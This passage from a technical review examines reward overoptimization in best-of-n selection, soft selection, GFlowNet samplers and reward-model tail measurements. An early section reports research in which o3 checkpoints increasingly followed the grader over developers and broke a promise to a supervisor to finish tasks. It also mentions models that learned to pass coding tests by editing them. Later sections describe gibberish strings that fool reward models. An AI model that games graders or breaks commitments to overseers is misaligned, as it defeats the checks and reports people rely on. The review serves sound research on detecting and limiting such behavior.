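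A trained policy can also learn something general about how its outputs are scored. It works without the reward model, which best-of-n needs to score every candidate, so it must rely on what it learned. It can learn to infer what the grader (the automated process that scores outputs) rewards and do that, a strategy that works across many tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this strategy in four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

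The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain behavior and developers or users who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The two copies' behavior should then differ in one direction if the model follows its developers and in the opposite direction if it follows the grader. The researchers first checked the method on models trained to follow a known party, and it identified the right party in most tests.

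On average over 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on. Conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, showed little change. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
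|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in which it learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python problems, this version shifted toward that style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

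In the exponential tilt, an output's probability depends on its reference probability and its actual score. The late checkpoint's behavior also depended on what it had read about the scoring. A policy like this could exploit a grader's known weakness on its first attempt at a new task, without having sampled that error before. This resembles adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to show. They warned that their scaling laws may break down once models are capable of it.

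Højmark and colleagues stress that their evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and that most of their tests are short, simple programming tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than beliefs about the grader. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The graders in coding tasks are often unit tests rather than learned reward models, and the experiments did not relate the tendency to a gold reward or a KL divergence. It is unknown how much the tendency would shift the fitted curves.

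## Experiments with softer selection and with reward-proportional sampling

A developer who distrusts a learned reward can draw fewer samples or stop training early. They can also keep the same samples but favor the highest-scoring ones less strongly, or train a sampler to produce outputs in proportion to their reward instead of maximizing it.

### Tuning the softness

Khalaf and colleagues compared ordinary and soft best-of-n with a rule they call best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. When scores are uniform between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson multiplies the probability of an output with score u by (μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1)), which is nearly exponential in u. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the exponential tilt with the same mean score. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that best-of-Poisson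 can substitute for KL-regularized reinforcement learning without training. This holds if the reward is an output's percentile, but it can fail badly with raw scores, because best-of-Poisson uses only the ranking, while the tilt also depends on the size of each score.

HedgeTune, their algorithm for finding the point where the slope of true reward is zero, can set n, λ or μ. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, and converts the proxy rewards to percentiles. The true rewards might come from a language model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration. But the result depends on the prompts, the language model and the reward model, so changing any of them could make it out of date.

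The first experiment used 60,000 generated answers to one summarization prompt and an artificial reward error. For most answers the true reward equalled the proxy reward, but among those with the highest proxy rewards, it fell as the proxy reward rose. When this error affected the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ had a mean true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50.

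The second experiment used small reward models with 44 million parameters and a larger reward model as the gold reward. Each small model was trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with 25% label noise, and then scored 12,600 stored answers to each of 800 prompts. In cases where the gold reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ kept it at its peak value for large n. Some of the small models matched the gold reward so poorly that any optimization against them lowered it, and the best λ was zero.

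In these experiments, soft selection does better than best-of-n only when n is too large. Anyone with the true rewards needed to tune λ could tune n instead and reach about the same peak.

Soft selection matches best-of-n with a well-chosen n less reliably when it uses raw scores instead of percentiles. In the earlier example with ordinary, good and rare defective outputs, best-of-38 reaches a mean true reward of 1.91, and tilting by percentile reaches 1.90 at λ ≈ 39. Tilting by raw score never gets above 1.25, even when defective outputs score only 4. HedgeTune's conversion to percentiles therefore provides some of the protection, because it discards the size of an exaggerated score.

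### A robot with a faulty simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. Every five control steps, they drew up to 75 candidate movements from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and ran each candidate in a physics simulator. They scored each predicted result on safety and progress, weighted equally, and executed the highest-scoring candidate.

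They then put errors into the simulator used for scoring but left the robot's actual environment unchanged. One error added noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The tests covered 60 cases with ten episodes each. An episode counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint.

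With one candidate, which amounts to no steering, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a constraint in 10.3%. The table gives both rates for 75 candidates. Its last column shows the degree of softness that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each error.

| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75: safe completion (violations) | Soft best-of-75: safe completion (violations) |
|---|---|---|
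| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% (7.8%) | 53.0% (5.2%) |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% (9.5%) | 52.2% (7.2%) |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% (9.8%) | 45.8% (8.2%) |

For the two errors in the arm's response, selection with intermediate softness was 8 to 9 points better than no steering, while ordinary best-of-75 was 4 to 5 points better. Very soft selection lost most of the gain. With noisy positions, neither kind of steering helped much.

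The extra gain from softness is uncertain. A difference of 4.3 points would be about one and a half standard errors if the 600 episodes per setting were independent. The researchers also picked the best of four degrees of softness after seeing the results. No single degree was best for both measures under every error.

Soft selection with a faulty simulator also completed more episodes safely than best-of-75 with a perfect one, which completed 49.8% safely but had fewer violations (4.5%). If this difference in safe completion is not chance, it is probably because even the perfect simulator looked only five steps ahead, so its score was still a proxy for how the whole episode would end. The benefit of softness may therefore not come only from the errors that the researchers added.

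More candidates caused clear harm on some tasks. In a soda handover with noisy positions, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. But Khattar and colleagues chose such tasks to illustrate the problem. Over all 60 cases and all three errors, best-of-75 was still slightly better than no steering, at 47.0%.

They also counted decisions in which the chosen movement looked safe in the faulty simulator but was not. With noisy positions, the count rose from 95 with five candidate movements to 161 with 75 candidates, even under a rule that rejected every movement with a predicted violation. No filter based on the same faulty predictions can remove these choices. Another remedy, refitting the weights on safety and progress, helped on one group of tasks near simulated people but made results worse overall when the arm responded too weakly in the simulator.

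### When the sharper rule is safer

Chatbot developers often combine a reward model with a safety filter, which also makes mistakes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a procedure that draws n answers, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring answer left. The procedure returns an unsafe answer if one passes the filter and outscores every safe answer that also passes. In the limit of large n, this is the same comparison between two maxima that Yano and colleagues analysed for correct and incorrect answers.

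In a toy version, 39% of draws were safe, 1% were unsafe but passed the filter, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe answers had lower true rewards but noisier scores. The chance of returning an unsafe answer rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192, while the mean true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, filtered the answers, and a separate classifier determined which were actually unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, and the same candidates and filter, it fell to 6.8%. In 1.6% of cases no safe answer passed the filter, so neither reward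 model could have selected one. The remaining difference came entirely from how the two reward models ranked safe answers against unsafe ones.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a softer rule, applying the chi-squared optimum to the answers that passed the filter. With Beaver, this kept the share of unsafe answers closer to what random selection from the filtered set would give. With Skywork, it did worse than best-of-256, returning 8.7% unsafe answers compared with 6.8%. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers, and the softer rule lost part of that advantage.

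They prove a guarantee for any rule with a limited coverage coefficient C, measured relative to the filtered answers. If a share κ of those answers is unsafe, the rule returns an unsafe answer with probability at most

κ + √((C − 1) κ(1 − κ)).

For κ = 9.1% and C = 2, the bound is 38%, far more than even best-of-256 with Beaver produced. The bound does not grow with n, but it is too loose to decide between the two rules for a particular reward model.

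### Changing the score instead of the sharpness

Every rule so far reweights outputs by score alone, so none can achieve a mean true reward above the highest point of the conditional-mean curve m(u). A better score changes that curve. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty from the reward of unusual answers, then pick the answer with the highest resulting score. The penalty is the squared prediction error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This error is large on answers unlike those the network has seen.

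They tested this "caution" method with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 draws. The reward model was OASST, which was also the weakest in Huang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K training problems, so its training data didn't include problems from the other two tests in the table. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

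| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly removed the decline at large n and also raised the peak by 3.3 points, which a better choice of n for the original reward could not have done. The choice of features also mattered, since accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% when Yu and colleagues used random features instead of the reward model's own.

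The results on the other tests are more ambiguous. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so the comparison was partly with a reward model that did more harm than good. Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the penalty favored a correct answer in the required format over a wrong, wordier answer that didn't follow it. Preferring typical answers would hurt results on problems where the best answer is unusual, such as an unfamiliar but valid proof.

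### How reward noise changes a reward-proportional sampler

GFlowNets usually have no reference policy to limit their errors. Suppose that the true reward of an object x is R(x), the learned reward is R(x) + ε(x), and both are non-negative. Let Z be the sum of the true rewards. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. For exact sampling in proportion to the learned or the true reward, it is at most

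Σ|ε(x)| / Z.

When sampling is proportional to reward, errors in the learned reward change the sampling distribution by a total variation distance of at most Σ|ε|/Z, the total absolute error divided by the total reward. Changing the rewards while keeping the old normalization changes the probabilities by Σ|ε|/Z in total. Correcting the normalization adds at most the same amount again, and the total variation distance is half the total change in the probabilities.

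Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, gives a bound on the KL divergence instead. If the errors are small and independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected divergence from the true target is at most

(σ²/2)(1/R_min² + N/Z²),

where N is the number of objects and R_min the lowest reward. The derivation contains a sign error. To second order, the expected divergence is

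(σ²/2)(Σ(1/R(x))/Z − N/Z²).

With a single object, the divergence must be zero, and only the second formula gives zero. For small errors, the sign error makes Yu's bound looser but not false. Otherwise, the result is the quadratic law for small errors in the exponential tilt, with log R as the score and the relative error ε/R as the error.

The total-error bound is simpler and can be much tighter. Suppose 10,000 good objects have reward 1 and 990,000 poor ones have reward 0.001, so that Z is 10,990, and every error is plus or minus 0.0001. Yu's bound on the divergence is then 0.005 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is K nats, the total variation distance is at most √(K/2), which is 5% here. The total-error bound gives 0.9%. Yu's bound is looser because it is calculated as if every object had the lowest reward.

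Yu also bounds the increase in the training loss. This bound is proportional to Z²/R_min⁴, which comes to about a trillion in this example. However, an intermediate step of the proof implies that for a well-trained sampler the increase is roughly the average squared relative error, which is at most 0.01 here. The fourth power of R_min therefore comes from loose steps in the proof, not from a property of GFlowNets.

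Yu suggests adding a small constant to every reward to reduce the effect of noise. In the example, adding 0.01 would lower the share of good objects among the samples from 91% to 48%, because there are so many poor objects. Yu also suggests multiplying all rewards by a constant, but for a learned reward this multiplies the errors by the same constant and leaves every sampling probability unchanged.

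In this example, if one poor object has a learned reward 100 points too high, it makes up only 0.9% of the reward-proportional samples, whereas argmax would choose it every time. An error of just 0.01 on every object distorts the samples far more, but it would not change which object argmax chooses.

### Biological sequences and molecules

Researchers have tested GFlowNets with learned rewards mainly in biology, where laboratory data or a stronger model can supply the true score. Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, compared a GFlowNet with DynaPPO, a reinforcement learning method that maximizes a learned reward. Their main GFlowNet also gave a bonus to sequences about which the reward model was uncertain, and it trained partly on sequences with known scores. Diversity in the table is the average distance between proposed sequences.

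| Task and measure | GFlowNet without additions | GFlowNet with additions | DynaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial peptides, true score | 0.868 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| Antimicrobial peptides, diversity | 11.3 | 22.3 | 12.1 |
| Short DNA sequences, true score | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Short DNA sequences, diversity | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Fluorescent proteins, true score | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On peptides, the plain sampler had a lower score than the maximizer and about the same diversity. With the additions, it became much more diverse and matched the maximizer's score. On DNA, both samplers had clearly higher true scores than the maximizer but were less diverse. Higher diversity and a higher true score thus did not go together, and the main version's results reflect both sampling and the additions. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the methods also differed in other ways.

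Both the sampler and the maximizer failed on fluorescent proteins. The known sequences were all mutations of one protein, and Jain and colleagues explain that a reward model fitted to a biased part of such data can have false peaks outside that part. The three methods whose proposals stayed closest to the known sequences scored between 0.76 and 0.83. On this task, staying near the data mattered much more than whether a method sampled or maximized.

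*Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) built this idea into a GFlowNet. The method takes a high-scoring known sequence and erases each position with probability δ, and the GFlowNet fills in the gaps. Setting δ = 1 generates the whole sequence from scratch, while δ = 0.05 changes about 12 of the 238 positions in a fluorescent protein. The method lowers δ further where the predictions of several copies of the reward model differ.

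The researchers first made the DNA task harder by starting from only 1,024 similar, low-scoring sequences. Laboratory measurements exist for every possible sequence of this length, so they could check the reward model everywhere. It was accurate near its training data, but its correlation with the true score fell as sequences became less similar to that data. Restricting the search substantially improved the GFlowNet's true scores.

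In further tests on RNA, DNA and two proteins, with ten rounds of 128 new sequences each, the restricted version had higher mean scores than the ordinary GFlowNet and all the other methods. Most of the other methods never found a protein sequence better than the best one in the starting data. The gain shrank as δ increased. On RNA and fluorescent proteins, the restricted sampler was more accurate but slightly less diverse than the ordinary one. In effect, Kim and colleagues replaced the uniform base with one concentrated around known sequences, which acts much like a reference policy.

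In *Beyond the Proxy*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much worse a GFlowNet performs when its reward is imperfect. They trained one GFlowNet on a reward model fitted to 1,500 molecules and another on the model that served as the true reward. The table gives the average true reward of the best molecules among 5,000 samples.

| Source of the molecules | Best 10 | Best 100 | Best 1,000 |
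|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler that produced the training data | 7.53 | 7.22 | 6.50 |
| GFlowNet trained on the learned reward | 7.63 | 7.28 | 6.64 |
| GFlowNet trained on the true reward | 7.72 | 7.41 | 6.80 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 7.73 | 7.45 | 6.81 |

The GFlowNet with the learned reward achieved between a third and a half of the improvement achieved with the true reward, though the differences are not large compared with the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues' own method did as well as training on the true reward. It learns from the recorded rewards of known molecules, without using a reward model to score new ones.

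Three offline reinforcement learning methods did much worse, averaging 5.6 or less for the best 1,000 molecules. But they learned from the recorded data instead of the learned reward, so this was not a comparison between sampling and maximizing the same proxy.

Counting only the best molecules also hides a sampler's failures. A sampler that produces 4,000 useless molecules and 1,000 excellent ones gets a perfect result on all three measures. These measures are reasonable for a laboratory that can test thousands of candidates, but they would be a poor way to evaluate a chatbot that gives each user one answer.

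### The case for sampling, and what diversity buys

The main argument for sampling in this literature is that it produces a varied batch of candidates for later testing. Jain and colleagues describe a drug pipeline that might screen a million candidates by computer, a thousand in cell experiments, ten in animals and one in people. Similar candidates are likely to fail for the same reason, so a varied batch is more likely to contain at least one success, even if the first screening was wrong about some kinds of candidate.

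Suppose candidates come in ten groups, and each group independently has a 50% chance of being useless. A batch from a single group fails completely half the time, while a batch that covers all ten fails completely only about 0.1% of the time. In both batches, a randomly chosen candidate has a 50% chance of working. Diversity helps because a better test later picks out the successes. Without that test, diversity does not raise the average true reward. A maximizer can also produce a diverse batch if it optimizes the batch as a whole instead of each candidate separately.

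Papers on GFlowNets sometimes treat diverse sampling and robustness to reward errors as one property. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) calls diverse, high-scoring samples "crucial for robustness to proxy misspecification". It measures how closely a sampler matches its target distribution and how many separate groups of high-scoring objects it finds. At least two of its six tasks define the target with a learned model. A sampler can match a learned reward perfectly, including its errors, so these measurements are evidence of accurate and diverse sampling but not of robustness to those errors.

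The total-error bound gives a stronger argument that reward-proportional sampling is robust. The sampler draws an object with learned reward r with probability r divided by the sum of all learned rewards, so one exaggerated score has little effect unless it is comparable to that sum. An optimizer that searches for the top score can be misled by one exaggerated score even when that score is much smaller than the sum.

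The protection depends on how sharply the learned reward separates good objects from poor ones. Jain and colleagues estimate that there are around 10^60 possible biological sequences, and nearly all of them are useless. With a uniform base, even tiny rewards for useless objects can add up to more than the total reward for good ones. A developer can counter this by raising the reward to a power k, but that also magnifies errors.

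Suppose there are 1,000 good objects with a learned reward of 1, a billion poor objects with a learned reward of 0.001, and one defective object with a learned reward of 2. The table shows what the sampler produces.

| Power k | Good | Poor | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% |

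Because R^k equals exp(k log R), sampling in proportion to R^k is an exponential tilt with log R as the score and k as λ. At k = 1 the sampler is safe from the defective object but almost useless. At k = 3 it works very well, and by k = 20 it is close to argmax. The robustness of reward-proportional sampling therefore depends on k, just as the tilt's depends on λ. Choosing k well requires some knowledge of the true rewards, as HedgeTune does.

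A good reference policy rarely produces useless outputs, so their large number matters less. With such a policy as its base, the linear sampler can be safe without being useless, but in the earlier example it improved very little on the reference policy.

### Samplers that miss their target

These calculations assume that the sampler draws exactly from its target distribution, which training doesn't guarantee. A GFlowNet learns by correcting mismatches between inflow and outflow along the routes it samples. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) points out that it can't correct mismatches in regions it never visits. The usual update ignores that changing the network also changes which routes it samples. Including this effect would discourage exploration, because the sampler could then reduce its measured error by avoiding regions where the error is large.

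A low training loss is also an imperfect sign of success. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* gives an upper bound on the error in the flow along a complete route. This bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, though the actual error may be smaller. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the error in the final distribution to the size of the training gradient plus a term for what the network cannot represent. Training can therefore stall while the sampler is some distance from its target.

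Such failures could make reward errors less or more harmful. A sampler that never discovers a small group of overrated objects will not produce them, just as best-of-n with a small n is unlikely to find them. A sampler that concentrates on a few high-scoring groups loses the diversity that motivated its use and becomes more like a maximizer. A test with a known true reward therefore evaluates the trained sampler, not exact reward-proportional sampling.

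Training is harder still for large language models. *GFlowRL* (2026), from Microsoft Research, finds that a learned estimate of the total reward for each prompt can make training unstable, and removes it. The method also limits the influence of answers whose probability is far out of line with their reward. These could include answers with greatly exaggerated rewards, so the limit might slow the rise in their probability. But the paper argues for matching probabilities to rewards because this encourages diverse reasoning, which is a different benefit from robustness to errors in the reward.

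## Measured tails of real reward models

The theorems on KL-regularized optimization give opposite results for light-tailed and heavy-tailed error, so it matters which kind real reward models have. Measuring the error X requires the true reward, which is rarely available. Researchers therefore measure the tail of the proxy reward U, which requires only a reward model and outputs to score.

### How to measure a tail

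A quantile plot compares the sorted scores with the values a chosen distribution would produce. In a plot against the normal distribution, normal scores lie on a straight line, and a heavier upper tail bends the right end of the line upward. In a plot against the exponential distribution, the line stays straight or flattens if the tail is light and keeps getting steeper if it is heavy.

The Hill estimator puts a number on the tail. Sort the scores from the highest down, U₁ ≥ U₂ ≥ …, choose a number k, and compute

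H = (1/k) Σ log(Uᵢ/Uₖ₊₁), summed over the k highest scores.

If P(U > x) falls like x^(−a), the logarithm of the ratio between a top score and the threshold averages 1/a, so H estimates 1/a. A small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k includes scores from outside the tail. Researchers therefore plot H against k and look for a range where H levels off.

A single value of H can be misleading because H is positive even for light-tailed scores and, for them, shrinks only slowly as the threshold rises. Computed from the top 1% of a very large sample, H is 0.33 for the power law x^(−3), 0.18 for the exponential distribution and 0.13 for the standard normal. H also depends on the zero of the reward, which is arbitrary after Bradley-Terry fitting. Adding 10 to every score from the power law lowers H from 0.33 to 0.13, the same value as for the normal.

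*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) avoids the second problem by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. The distribution's shape parameter ξ is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for scores with an upper limit. With N scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N. The top 1% of 30,000 scores contains 300, so the standard error is about 0.06 if ξ is zero. A sample of this size cannot reliably distinguish an exponential tail from a power law with exponent 10.

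### The first measurements

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues published measurements of two reward models that are now old, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

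| Reward model and inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, random tokens | Close to normal |
| Starling 7B, random tokens | Heavier than normal; H near 0.20 for the highest scores but unstable below them; one outlier |
| Starling 7B, text from Llama | Close to normal with a longer lower tail; H never levels off |

Kwa and colleagues call the Starling result on random tokens ambiguous. H = 0.20 would mean a power law with exponent 5, but an exponential distribution gives nearly the same value at its top 1%. They give more weight to the result for text from Llama, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens, and conclude that the reward models are probably light-tailed. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution or check whether its parameters stay stable as the threshold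 changes.

Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them with an algorithm that repeatedly replaced tokens in a 133-token sequence to raise its Starling score. The best sequence scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of −1,340 under Llama. This is about 10 nats per token, nearly as improbable as picking each token at random. A policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and they calculated that it raises the mean score by 0.026. The subtraction they print gives 0.019, perhaps because of a lost minus sign. If scores are normally distributed, keeping only the top outputs at the same divergence would raise the mean by nearly five standard deviations.

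Such a sequence would matter at low divergence only if its score were enormous. At a divergence of 1 nat, a policy can produce it 0.075% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, the exponential tilt raises the mean score by 1.41 standard deviations at the same divergence, so the sequence would need a score about 1,900 standard deviations above the mean to match that gain. But this calculation covers one sequence, and a large family of similar sequences would have a higher total probability and require correspondingly less divergence. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched only a tiny part of the space.

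### More recent reward models

Later papers have examined the score distributions of newer reward models, usually to justify assuming that the scores are normally distributed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to a 1-billion-parameter language model's attempts at competition mathematics. The full distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but a normal curve closely fitted the top 20% of scores in all nine additional cases plotted. *BEACON* (2025) reports that scores from another reward model, Nemotron, are roughly normal, with occasional low outliers.

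In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold model's scores for 8,192 responses had negative skewness, between −0.75 and −0.22, on each of four prompts. The lower tail is longer, as it was for Starling on text from Llama. This is mildly reassuring about high scores, but skewness describes the whole distribution, and the scores came from the gold model rather than a proxy.

A normal curve fits the top 20% well, but this may not distinguish a normal tail from an exponential one, because a normal curve with a low mean and a large variance is almost exponential over its upper part. The distinction matters because, with exponential error, the exponential tilt is undefined once λ reaches some finite value.

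Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also use the Hill estimator, separately for each prompt, but define a heavy tail differently. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1, model the probability of scoring within a distance d of the maximum as d^(1/κ), and call the distribution heavy-tailed when κ is large. At κ = 4, 32% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with one in 100 million at κ = 0.25. Both distributions are bounded, so they are light-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense. Hsu and colleagues recommend more cautious selection when κ is large. Caution is reasonable there because small errors decide the winner when a third of the answers have almost the same score, not because of rare extreme errors.

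### Scores that sampling does not find

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train language models to produce meaningless strings that get high scores from reward models. They compared these strings with answers from GPT-5 and with random tokens. The table gives mean scores from two reward models, the first of which topped RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

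| Inputs | Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Gibberish, first version of the attack | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish, second version | 43.8 | 14.8 |

The Llama-based model is the one whose top scores looked normal in the competition mathematics test. Its scores for random strings have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, estimated from the average gap between the highest and lowest of eight scores. The best attack therefore scored more than 70 standard deviations above the mean for random strings. Nobody could have inferred from a feasible sample of random strings that such scores exist.

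Kwa and colleagues might have missed strings like these because they searched short sequences. In one version of the attack on the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens of the gibberish scored about 7 on average, and the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30.

How much a KL penalty would help depends on the probability of these strings under an ordinary chat model, which Zhang, Huo and colleagues did not report. At 10 nats per token, a 2,048-token string has a log-probability of about −20,600. A lead of 26 points over a good answer offsets that only when λ exceeds about 780. The threshold could be far lower, because the strings are repetitive, which makes later tokens easier to predict, and because many variants may score equally well. Some experiments use a weaker penalty than λ = 780, such as the runs by Wolf and colleagues with λ = 10,000, though on a different reward scale.

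Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Rényi penalties for heavy-tailed rewards, repeated this kind of attack with a penalty. They describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they artificially made the tails heavier in their other experiments, but they left the scores unchanged in this one. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model against the Llama-based Skywork reward model and used a separate OpenAssistant reward model for the gold reward.

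They estimated E[exp(tU)] for a range of t and compared it with the value for a normal distribution. This average normalizes the exponential tilt, so it measures the tail in the way that matters for KL-regularized optimization. Under a KL penalty, the average grew faster than the normal value. The proxy reward kept rising with divergence, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the upper tail was lighter and the gold reward levelled off.

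The experiment shows that optimization can produce a heavier tail than appears in ordinary outputs. It is weaker evidence for Rényi penalties because, as in the authors' other experiments, the form and strength of the penalty changed together. The gold reward is also hard to interpret, because the OpenAssistant model scored the decoded strings without their prompts, and a reward model's score for gibberish may not reflect quality.

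A heavy tail during training can also be temporary. In the stronger attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues on the Llama-based model, outputs scored −18 on average before training, but 9 of 800 scored above the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. After training, all 800 did, and eight outputs for the same prompt typically scored within two points of each other. A policy that has fully learned to exploit an error produces outputs that exploit it nearly every time, so its scores no longer have a noticeable tail. Developers who monitor training for outliers could miss a completed exploit unless they also watch the mean.

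### What a sample of scores can show

If none of N sampled outputs has some property, the property's probability could still be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence). For the 16,000 sequences from Llama, that is one in 5,300. Best-of-100 multiplies the probability of any kind of output by at most 100, so outputs of a kind absent from the sample would make up at most about 2% of its results, but the exponential tilt has no such cap.

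A sample also covers only a limited range of KL divergence. Finding a typical output of a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is K nats takes roughly e^K draws from the reference policy, so a sample of 16,000 covers up to about 9.7 nats. Reinforcement learning runs often go well beyond that.

The choice of outputs and prompts also affects the result. Starling looked clearly light-tailed on text from Llama but not on random tokens. Pooling prompts can make tails look heavier than they are. If scores are normal on every prompt, with standard deviation 1 on half of them and 3 on the other half, the pooled scores have a kurtosis of 4.9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. (Kurtosis measures how common extreme values are.) Pooling can also hide a heavy tail that occurs on only a few prompts. The exponential tilt applies to one prompt at a time, so per-prompt measurements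 are more relevant.

Even if we knew the distribution of U exactly, the error would remain uncertain. Kwa and colleagues note that U can be light-tailed while V and X are both heavy-tailed, but they don't expect this in practice. It may be more common than they think. If a few answers do enormous harm and the reward model doesn't detect the harm, it gives them ordinary scores. The true reward V then has a heavy lower tail and the error X = U − V has a heavy upper tail, but neither shows in the scores. Optimization makes this worse only if such answers are more common among high scores, and we can't tell from the distribution of U whether they are.

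### Why true reward falls without heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues note that these measurements seem to conflict with the scaling experiments that used a gold reward. Open reward models look light-tailed, and light-tailed error that is independent of the true reward should not cause overoptimization. Yet in those experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased.

The theorems rule out less than this summary suggests. For the exponential tilt, independent error never lowers the true reward at any λ, provided the tilt exists. For best-of-n, a light tail guarantees improvement only in the limit. Suppose the true reward V is standard normal and the error is 10 for a random one in 1,000 outputs and zero for the rest. This error is bounded and independent of V, but the conditional-mean curve m(u) climbs to about 5 at a score of 5, drops to −3.6 at a score of 6, and rises again.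 The mean true reward of best-of-n peaks at 2.3 near n = 150, falls to 0.9 near n = 2,500 and recovers to 3.2 by n = 1,000,000, so a test that stopped at a few thousand draws would show ordinary overoptimization.

The function m(u) never decreases if the independent error meets a stronger condition, which is that its density is log-concave (the logarithm of the density never curves upward). Normal error meets this condition, but rare outliers of any size can break it.

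At least five explanations could therefore reconcile the measurements with the experiments, and they have different implications for m(u) and other observations.

| Explanation | m(u) on reference outputs | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|
| Error depends on true reward | Rises, then falls | True reward can end below the reference policy's |
| Incorrect answers have the wider spread of scores | Peaks where the two groups' means and variances imply, then falls toward 0 | The fall is steeper when the spreads differ more |
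| Training leaves the data distribution | May rise throughout | Trained policies do worse than reference outputs with the same score |
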